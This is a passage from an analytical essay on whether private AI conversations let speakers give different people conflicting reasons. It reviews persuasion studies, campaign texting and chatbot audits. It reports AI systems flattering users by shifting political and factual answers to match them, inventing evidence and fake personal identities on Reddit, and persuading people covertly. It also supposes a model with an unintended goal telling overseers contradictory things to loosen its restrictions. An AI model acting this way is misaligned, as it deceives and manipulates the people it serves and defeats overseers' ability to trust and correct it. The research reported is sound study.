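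The AI's mismatched posts scored only 4.55. On this measure, a wrong profile lowered the score by about 0.4 points and a right one did not raise it. Caffier and colleagues made the mismatch as complete as they could, and a campaign's errors would usually be smaller. Still, if a correct guess gains *g* and a wrong one loses *l*, tailoring helps on average only when the chance of guessing correctly is above *l* / (*g* + *l*). If a wrong guess loses three times as much as a correct one gains, the speaker has to be right more than three quarters of the time.

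### Tailoring by answering

A conversation avoids much of this guesswork because the listener supplies the information. In the *Science* study, conversations moved people further than 200-word messages by the same model, by 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 points for GPT-4.5. Those gaps are several times larger than the gain from personal data. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage, but their conversations lasted a few minutes at most, while those in the *Science* study averaged nine.

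A nine-minute conversation may persuade people more than a 200-word message because it responds to what they say, but it also contains more facts and holds their attention for longer. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having some participants read the transcript of a stranger's conversation, which would contain as many facts but none chosen in response to the reader.

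Conversation may also explain why profiles add so little. In the study of genetically modified food, participants began by telling the chatbot what worried them. The version without a profile could then address that worry directly, and knowing that the person was 30 and lived in a city would hardly have helped. If that is right, the 0.43 points in the *Science* study measure what a profile adds to a system that can already respond to people's concerns. A profile could be worth more in a letter or an advertisement, where the persuader can't ask about those concerns. Matz and colleagues' results would fit this explanation, but Hackenburg and Margetts also tested written messages, and their results would not.

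### Varying the wording and varying the promise

Premise 4 is weak when applied to the wording of a message. Suppose the shift from a good generic message is worth 1 unit to the senator. At the rate in the *Science* study, tailoring would add about 0.05. If exposure would do her 5 units of harm, tailoring that could embarrass her is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of exposure by less than one percentage point. Changes of style alone carry no such risk, but she could make them just as safely in front of a common audience, so they give her no reason to avoid one.

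There is less evidence about giving different people different arguments. In most of these experiments, the model had to argue for a fixed conclusion but could choose its own arguments. Argyle and colleagues found that it mostly made the same ones to everybody. Nobody told it to talk only about jobs to one person and only about war to another. Tappin and colleagues' results suggest that, for some issues, a speaker who had pretested both arguments might gain more than 0.43 points.

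Promises differ from the messages in these experiments, which were tested for how far they changed people's minds about a fixed proposal or cause. Argyle and colleagues even argued against every participant's existing opinion. A senator who makes conflicting promises doesn't need to change anyone's opinion. The parts manufacturer already wants the tariff to end soon and the mill workers already want it to last, so she only has to make each believe that they will get what they want. She could come close to this without lying by selecting from her record. Kellogg Insight raises the possibility that a politician who has made hundreds of statements could have an AI tool show each voter only the one that best fits that voter's values.

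People who respond alike to an argument may still want opposite policies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that promising to end the tariff in two years raises the manufacturer's support for the senator by 20 points and lowers a mill worker's by 20, and that promising to make it permanent does the reverse. Making the same promise to both gains her nothing on average. If she promises each what they want, and both believe her, she gains an average of 20 points, so *G* is 20.

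## The strength, cost and reach of private AI conversations

The senator can win votes with conflicting promises only if people hear them. Premise 2 of the escape argument is that AI systems let her address each person privately, persuasively and at scale. This depends on how persuasive the conversations are, what they cost, and whether she can get people to talk to the system, which campaigns found hard in 2026.

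### How far one conversation moves people

In their 2025 *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The accepted manuscript gives 76,977 participants, but *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) gives more than 42,000. The larger number may include some people more than once, because some had a second conversation.

On average, a conversation moved people by around 10 points on the 100-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a campaign combining the best model, instructions, training and personal data they had tested would move people by 15.9 points, and those initially opposed by 26.1. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

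A campaign wouldn't need the largest models to do this. Across the models the researchers tested, ten times as much computing power in the initial training was associated with a gain in persuasiveness of about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve draft replies from a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. With this help, the small model persuaded people at least as well as the older version of GPT-4o.

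Conversations with AI seem to change voters' views of candidates less than their views of policies. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk for about six minutes with an AI system that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, the pro-Harris system moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump system moved Harris supporters just over two points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland and found larger effects in both countries.

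### From a tie with ordinary people to a lead over experts

Early comparisons found AI and human persuaders about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled 12 comparisons, with 17,422 participants, from seven studies found in a search that ended in May 2025. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09.

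That average covers very different experiments. Of the 12 comparisons, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven had participants read a single message to which they could not reply. As the reviewers added the studies in order of date, the estimate moved from a slight human advantage to roughly zero. They warned that better models might not explain the change, since the later studies also relied more on conversation.

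Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used newer models and much stronger human opponents. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, then discussed it for a median of about 14 minutes with either a person or an AI system, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

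| Human persuaders | Points moved by the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did 1.0 point better afterwards, which could be chance, and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

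AI was also more persuasive than humans among participants who initially opposed the position. Of these, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans.

The fourth experiment measured how much people gave to charity. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Persuading someone to give up 21 pence of an unexpected pound is easier than changing their vote, but the canvassers and the AI had the same task.

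Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A senator who relied on such conversations would want to hold them shortly before election day.

The canvassers and debaters also talked to people privately, one at a time, so these results don't compare private conversation with public speech. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) offers a closer comparison for the senator. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, seven leading models persuaded people better than standard campaign advertisements did. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Earlier research had suggested that language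 models were no better than ordinary campaign methods. None of these studies tested a town meeting, but on present evidence a voter who agrees to a conversation will be persuaded more than one who watches an advertisement.

### Why the volume of information matters

Elite debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and spent about a minute and a half on each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether these differences mattered by making one version of the AI write messages of about the debaters' length and wait about as long as they did before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a plausible range from −1.7 to 1.6.

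The slower AI also made fewer claims that could be checked, about 12 per conversation compared with about 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims each group made accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how much they persuaded people. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and humans was small enough to be due to chance. False claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

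This evidence doesn't quite isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the slower AI's messages also differed from the fast one's in length and speed. Someone who receives 294 words all at once may have less opportunity to think of objections. But when Hackenburg and colleagues analysed the number of claims and the number of words together, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion. In their *Science* study, too, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

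It is less clear why more claims persuade people better. Each claim might add a little, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A system that makes 37 claims might also be more likely to hit on the one that matters to a particular listener. If so, it gets some of the benefit of tailoring without knowing anything about the listener, which would help explain why giving it a profile of them adds so little.

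Volume may also explain why the older studies found a tie. If a model writes only one message of under 200 words and is compared with a human message of similar length, it cannot say more than the human.

The senator has a reason to prefer private conversations even if she has nothing to hide, because she can make more claims in them. She can't fit 37 claims into a thirty-second advertisement, or into a town meeting where other people want to speak. She could put them all on a website, but few voters would read the whole thing.

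### What a persuaded voter costs

Canvassers have always been able to talk to voters privately, but their time is expensive. Fourteen-minute conversations with a million voters would take about 233,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for more than a hundred people. An AI system removes nearly all of that labour, though a campaign still has to pay to find voters who will talk.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) include the cost of getting voters into a conversation. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The cost per persuaded voter is therefore the cost of getting one person into a conversation, divided by the share of conversations that succeed. Using simulations based on real-world figures,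 they estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The published version, which Simon quotes, gives $75 as the upper figure. A saving of between a quarter and about a half is useful to a campaign but not revolutionary.

An invented example shows how much the estimate depends on reaching people. Suppose a text message costs the senator 3 cents, one recipient in a hundred starts a conversation, and one conversation in twenty wins a vote. Each conversation costs her $3 and each vote $60. If only one recipient in two hundred starts a conversation, each vote costs $120, which is more than she would pay for ordinary campaigning. If a better model then wins a vote in one conversation in ten, the cost falls back to $60.

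Even at a low price, the number of votes she can buy is limited. With the original numbers, a million texts bring her 10,000 conversations and 500 votes. To get more, she has to text the same people again, and those who ignored the first message are likely to be harder to reach. Chen, Kalla and colleagues similarly concluded in 2025 that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies, because it was difficult to expose enough people to them. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

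The models have become more persuasive since then, so each conversation may now win more votes than the simulations assumed. That would improve only the second step.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A persuader could avoid asking for anyone's attention by working through a chatbot that people already use for other things. The political scientist Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the cost estimate, tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 people. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly gave participants one of three experiences:

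- Some used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
- Some used an ordinary chatbot.
- The rest used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

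The comparison is somewhat unequal. The open conversation came after the period of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade. The covert chatbot also had to wait for people to mention one particular economic policy, which anyone who used it mainly for recipes and emails would rarely have done. Its small effect therefore doesn't show that hidden arguments fail when people hear them. But a persuader who relies on everyday chatbot use faces the same limit, so the low figure is a fair guide to what this method achieves on a subject people seldom raise.

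The experiment is less discouraging for a campaign that approaches voters openly. The senator's system can say that it represents her and still tell each voter something different, so she doesn't need to hide that it is trying to persuade them. Its effect on voters would be closer to the larger one, provided that they answer.

### Getting voters to answer

Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, says that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes the experiments as "easy-mode persuasion". The participants had volunteered to spend time on a long exchange full of facts, whereas a canvasser has to make a case before the voter closes the door. The participants' willingness also suggests to Tadepalli that they didn't hold their beliefs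 very strongly.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 showed how much harder AI persuasion is outside an experiment. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns used AI systems to text voters. Staff give the system approved material and instructions on how to engage people. It can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one of these systems. He described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening.

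Convos, one company that sells these systems, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that target, according to OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026). Convos co-founder Tom Carroll said that anyone who receives a text can write back at any time for the rest of the campaign (Deseret News, 2026).

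In two campaigns that used chatbots, few of the targeted voters responded. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, the group Defend Our Courts used a Convos chatbot to text voters it had identified as undecided, in support of the candidate Chris Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that it texted more than 1.1 million people and that over 10,000 responded, which is about 0.9 percent. Tadepalli cites a midterm campaign in which 1.7 percent of targeted voters responded and between 10 and 20 percent of those kept talking for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

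Another firm, Vector Political, gave OPB more optimistic figures. Its partner Marty Santalucia said 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. But he also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Both statements could be true if the firm texts each person several times, or if it doesn't count a one-word reply as a conversation.

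These reply rates remove most of the advantage that AI has in experiments. If the senator texts a million voters and 1 percent have a conversation that moves each of them by 3.9 points, as the pro-Harris system did, the average shift across the million is about 0.04 points. An ordinary advertisement that moves its viewers by 1 point produces about the same average shift if 4 percent of those million voters see it.

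Phone calls might do better. In April 2026 a Republican operative told Axios that AI agents would soon call voters and try to persuade them (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). In the experiment reported in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations with AI changed people's views even when the system had no explicit instruction to persuade. But voters can hang up on an AI caller at least as easily as they can ignore a text.

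### Whether attention is a lasting limit

Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90 percent of that spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed minds late in the race, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

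This part of the argument is weaker than the part based on reply rates. An advertisement made with AI has room for only a few claims and can't answer a viewer's questions, so its failure is weak evidence about conversations. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons. And if only about one voter in a hundred replied to a campaign's chatbot, even a very strong effect on those voters could not have shown up in national results. The results rule out large-scale persuasion by AI in 2026, but they don't show that the conversations failed to persuade the people who had them.

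Tadepalli's evidence on foreign propaganda has the same limit. OpenAI's first report on the subject, in 2024, described five operations that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The operations' failure to find an audience supports the claim that attention is scarce, but it doesn't show what would have happened if people had listened.

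A speaker may not need many listeners, though. In Salcedo's model of private persuasion, the candidate's advantage grows as the share of the audience she needs gets smaller. A campaign that is 400 votes behind can win with the 500 votes in the invented example above, even though 990,000 of the million people who received the text never answered it.

The people who do answer are also unlikely to be a random sample. A retired teacher with no particular interest in steel will probably delete the senator's text. The parts manufacturer, whose business depends on how long the tariff lasts, has a good reason to spend fourteen minutes asking about it, and so does a worker at the mill. These are the listeners to whom the senator would most like to make conflicting promises. No study has yet measured whether people with more at stake reply more often, but if they do, average reply rates understate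 how useful private conversations would be to her. (They would also be the people most likely to remember what she promised.)

Attention is less of a problem when people start the conversation themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Someone who asks a chatbot which Senate candidate to support has already raised the subject, whereas the chatbot in Kalla's experiment had to wait for an opening. Shoppers also raise the subject themselves. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied hidden commercial influence on 2,012 people choosing an e-book with either a search engine or an AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI can persuade people to make purchases.

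Voters don't simply defer to these answers. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a 2026 survey in which 14 percent of respondents thought AI tools gave more accurate information about candidates than the candidates did, and 36 percent thought the opposite. Another 14 percent rated them equally accurate, and 36 percent thought neither was accurate. Trust in AI was higher among people under 35.

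Even a trusting voter is of limited use to a senator who doesn't run the chatbot. The company that runs it could tilt its answers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI may give its suppliers a great deal of power in this way. A candidate has to influence the chatbot mainly through what it can find about her. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a test on Georgia's 2026 Senate race, in which AI tools kept citing Democrat Jon Ossoff's campaign website because its issue pages were detailed and clearly labelled. Reporters, Georgia voters and his opponent could read those pages too. A senator who wanted a chatbot to tell the parts manufacturer that her tariff was temporary would have to publish that promise where the mill workers could also find it.

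## Whether AI speakers give different people conflicting reasons

A company that runs a chatbot, or a senator who runs her own system, can change what it tells each person without publishing anything. Premise 4 of the escape argument is that such speakers gain by telling different people different things. How much a contradiction harms the speaker depends on whether the speaker is a campaign using a model, a company whose model serves everyone, or a model pursuing its own goal.

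### Who speaks, and who pays for a contradiction

If the senator's system makes conflicting promises about the tariff to the parts manufacturer and the mill workers, both promises are hers. She gains any votes they win and loses votes if somebody compares them, just as if she had written two letters. But she can also say that the software made one of the promises without her knowledge. Private conversations make her less likely to be exposed, and that excuse, if believed, would limit the damage if she were.

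A company whose chatbot serves millions of people has usually made them no promises about policy, but it contradicts itself if the chatbot gives two people opposite answers to the same question. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the company's choice as a tradeoff. If the chatbot gives a direct answer on abortion, people can quote it as the company's position. If it agrees with whoever is asking, the company avoids that problem but may seem manipulative once people notice. If it declines to take a position, it is less useful. Each option hurts the company's reputation or loses it customers.

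A model might also pick up a goal in training that nobody intended, such as having fewer restrictions on what it does. It might then tell an engineer that a certain restriction makes it less safe, and tell a sales manager that the same restriction makes it safer but drives customers away. If the two compared what the model had told them, the company would have a problem to fix. The model would face consequences only if the company retrained or withdrew it, and the prospect of this could restrain the model only if its behaviour took such consequences into account.

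### Why repeating a reason may not change a model

The idea that speakers come to believe their public reasons was already the weakest part of Elster's theory, and it may not apply to AI at all. A model's replies depend on its weights (the numbers set by training) and the text it is working from. A system without memory starts each conversation from the same weights, so defending the tariff as a matter of national security ten thousand times would not change how it starts the next conversation.

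Earlier messages stay in the text of a conversation, so the manufacturer can hold the system to what it told him five minutes ago. A memory feature can let him do the same in later conversations. But notes about the manufacturer don't keep the system consistent with what it tells the mill workers, and they may help it work out what he would like to hear. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers used ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory to give it statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions on other topics. ChatGPT's answers varied with the politics it could infer from the statements.

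Further training does change the weights, so it is the nearest thing a model has to a change of belief. But the direction of the change depends on who supplies the feedback. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90 percent Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90 percent Republican. The copies then answered between 12 and 41 percent of new survey questions differently, depending on the model. These models moved toward what their listeners already thought, unlike Elster's speaker, who moves toward the principles she has stated in public.

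A shared audience also reduced disagreement between the copies. In a smaller experiment, Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced each copy's own feedback with feedback from the whole population. The share of questions on which the copies disagreed fell from 31.9 percent to 3.8 percent.

### One model arguing both sides

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI systems can argue for and against a claim about equally well. Most people would find it awkward to argue for a claim with one person and against it with another. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and almost all the theories they named were false. Each participant then discussed the theory with an AI system that argued either for or against it.

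The first of the four experiments used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a 100-point scale, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. In another experiment, which used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, the rise was 11.9 points and the fall was 12.9. In both experiments, the difference in size between the rise and the fall could be due to chance. But very large changes were more common when the model argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people in that group changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent when the model argued for the theory.

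In these experiments, GPT-4o tried to persuade people in the assigned direction in at least 97 percent of conversations, whichever side it was given. A speaker who wanted to argue opposite sides to different people for gain would therefore meet little resistance from this model. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so the experiments don't show a speaker choosing to do this.

In a third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It was still about as good at arguing against conspiracy theories, lowering belief by 11.0 points. But when it argued for them, it raised belief by only 4.6 points, about a third of the earlier effect. This was partly because it didn't argue for the theory at all in about 15 percent of those conversations. Often it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

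An accuracy rule promotes consistency because true statements can't contradict each other. If the senator's system could say only true things about the text of her bill, it couldn't tell the manufacturer that the duty expires and the mill workers that it doesn't. The rule would prevent some of the contradictions that a common audience would deter, even if nobody compared the conversations.

It would still leave the senator many ways to mislead people, however. A promise about what she will do next year is hard to check today. She could also mislead people with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. In their first three experiments, the quarter of conversations in which the model's claims for a conspiracy were most accurate still raised belief in it by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points.

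Some models also refuse instructions to mislead. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. A campaign could avoid such refusals by using another model.

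Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI had argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok had argued for it, that share rose by only 4 to 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance. People had become more convinced in private but were hardly more willing to say so publicly. This suggests that a public audience constrains listeners as well as speakers. Their reluctance could also help a private persuader, because people who are embarrassed to repeat a claim won't share it with anyone who could correct it.

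### What happens to accuracy when persuasion is the aim

A campaign is more likely to ask its system for persuasion than for accuracy. In a *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims that AI systems had made to British participants and rated 81 percent of them accurate. But the methods that made the systems more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

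On average, the systems made 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which 16.0 percent were inaccurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive methods, they estimated 22.5 claims per conversation, with 30.0 percent inaccurate. This raises the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from about one to nearly seven.

The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, since inaccuracy doesn't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model was no more persuasive. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

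The senator would therefore have little reason to ask for false claims, but she might get them anyway. If her system makes up a figure for steel imports in one conversation, it may make up a different one in the next. She could end up with thousands of contradictions that won her no votes but that a reporter could hold against her.

### Answers that change with the user's politics

The most direct way to look for conflicting answers is to have different kinds of users ask a system the same question. Timoneda did this with six systems in 7,500 conversations. The scripted users differed only in their politics, which they revealed through small talk before asking a question, such as whether abortion should be legal. They then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the replies. The abortion scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

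The table shows how often each system declined to take a position on abortion and how much its average answer varied between groups of users.

| System | Declined to take a position | Lowest and highest group average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | moderate for all groups |
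| Gemma 4 | 100% | no answers |

GPT-5.5 told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, while its answers to strongly conservative users averaged near the middle. DeepSeek's answers varied much more, but its averages cover only the minority of questions it answered. Claude varied mainly in how often it took a position, which it did in 35 percent of its replies to strongly conservative users and about 3 percent of its replies to everyone else.

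The systems were much more consistent where evidence or a settled moral judgment supports one answer. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, four systems gave sceptics almost the same answer as everyone else. Gemma declined to take a position with sceptics about half the time, but kept to the scientific consensus when it did answer.

Grok's answers on climate change are the clearest contradiction in the study, because they concern facts. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, its answers averaged 9.64 when it had no information about the user and 6.78 when the user was a strong sceptic. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that people are causing the warming but played down how serious it is. About a quarter fully supported the sceptic's position.

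Every system moved toward the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda concludes that all of them can adapt to the user and that their restraint on politics depends on the topic. A company can apparently hold its model to one answer where inconsistency would be embarrassing, but it has less reason to do so where users can't tell that others got a different answer.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found larger shifts in a simpler test. They asked six models survey questions and varied only whether the prompt opened with a sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat. Without that sentence, the models' answers were closer to those of Democratic voters on 70 to 77 percent of the most partisan questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican,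 this fell to between 14 and 43 percent.

The progressive Democrat got answers much closer to the default, possibly because the models already treated an anonymous questioner as a progressive. In 75 percent of cases, the models said an anonymous user wanted to hear the answer that Democrats prefer. Törnberg and Schimmel asked about opinions and offered fixed answers, so their result shows how easily models change sides when they have to choose one. It is weaker evidence about whether they would change a factual claim.

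A system can also get its facts right but leave some of them out. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on invented news items that contained evidence for both the left and the right. Replies left out one side's facts or arguments 9 percent of the time when the models had no information about the user, 20 percent when they had a description of the user's political type but no stated opinion, and 28 percent when the user had stated an opinion.

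These omissions resemble the one in the senator example, where the system talked to the parts manufacturer only about jobs. The comparison is imperfect because Fu and colleagues presented the description of the user as background for the model's analysis, which may have implied that the reply should be tailored. Also, AI judges decided what counted as an omission.

### Agreement without a plan

AI systems can give people different answers without anyone planning it. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The resulting tendency to agree with users is called *sycophancy*, and it can arise even when the developer treats both political sides alike. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on a balanced mixture of Democratic and Republican preferences, with each example labelled by the user's party. Mistral-7B then gave Democrats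 and Republicans different answers to 19 to 24 percent of new questions, compared with 3 to 4 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each model only once, so the size of the difference between the models is uncertain.

Planned contradiction and sycophancy can look the same in any pair of conversations, but their effects differ. A senator who plans her contradictions makes opposite promises to the manufacturer and the mill workers so that both vote for her. A sycophantic system makes each of them more confident in the view they already held, which benefits no one in particular. An outsider comparing many conversations could therefore check whether the different messages all push people toward the same result.

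By that test, most of the patterns in Timoneda's study look like sycophancy. Grok is harder to classify. The older Grok 3 moved toward both sides on abortion, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still moved toward conservatives but no longer toward liberals. The change fits the stated political aims of Grok's developer, xAI, but Timoneda notes that an outsider can't tell whether xAI intended it.

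Sycophancy is also a problem for a campaign that wants to be consistent. In the abortion conversations, DeepSeek and Mistral increasingly took the user's side while the user was still explaining their views, before any question was asked. If the senator's system did the same, it might assure the manufacturer that the tariff won't last just because he kept saying that it shouldn't. Because AI systems do this, her excuse would be more believable even if she had planned the promise.

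### Speakers with invented identities

The imperfection constraint depends on listeners knowing what a speaker stands to gain. The covert AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView could avoid it by inventing an identity. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 comments from 33 such accounts. In 42.9 percent, the account claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a personal history. In 46.1 percent, it referred to the identity of the person it was answering or of a group under discussion. At least one of the two appeared in 67.2 percent of comments.

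The accounts also appealed to personal experience in 64.7 percent of comments, although they had none. People arguing on the same forum mostly don't claim special authority. The University of Zurich researchers who ran the accounts had reportedly told the models not to prioritize ethical concerns, so other systems might invent less.

An AI system can give an invented speaker whatever interests would make its argument more persuasive. The senator's system could pose as a small manufacturer who supports the tariff despite having to pay more for steel. Elster suggested that accepting an argument against one's own interest is a sign of honesty, but the system would be faking that sign. A listener who tried to work out what the speaker stood to gain would get the wrong answer.

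The accounts did this in public, though, and posted an average of about 46 comments each. A suspicious user could have checked an account's other comments to see whether it had claimed to be someone else. A listener in a private conversation wouldn't have other comments to check. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't test whether any account's identities conflicted.

### Listeners who don't argue back

Listeners may also be less inclined to challenge an AI system than a person. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI chatbot and others they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view. People who thought they were talking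 to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

The reason seems to be that people see little point in trying to persuade an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many described its position as fixed in advance.

This could loosen the imperfection constraint. At the town meeting, the farmer might interrupt to ask the senator who gave her the idea for a steel tariff, and everyone would hear her answer. In private, the manufacturer has to raise that objection himself. If he thinks arguing with a chatbot is pointless, he may never do it, and a reason that suits the senator's donor too neatly can go unchallenged. The senator could benefit from this even if her system didn't pretend to be human.

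Someone who believes that an AI's position is fixed will probably also assume that the AI tells everyone the same thing. They would then treat a private message as if it were public, much as Heawood feared people would do with targeted advertisements. Timoneda's results show that this assumption would often be wrong.

It is unclear how far Tomaino's finding extends to politics. Nobody suspects a chatbot of having a stake in when people exercise, so participants had no reason to look for a hidden interest. By contrast, the manufacturer, whose business depends on the tariff, may argue about it with anyone who brings it up.

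### When AI influence resembles public deliberation

If AI systems mostly told people what they wanted to hear, their influence should look very different from that of an open debate. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the two, using results from four deliberative polls that covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbot design. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

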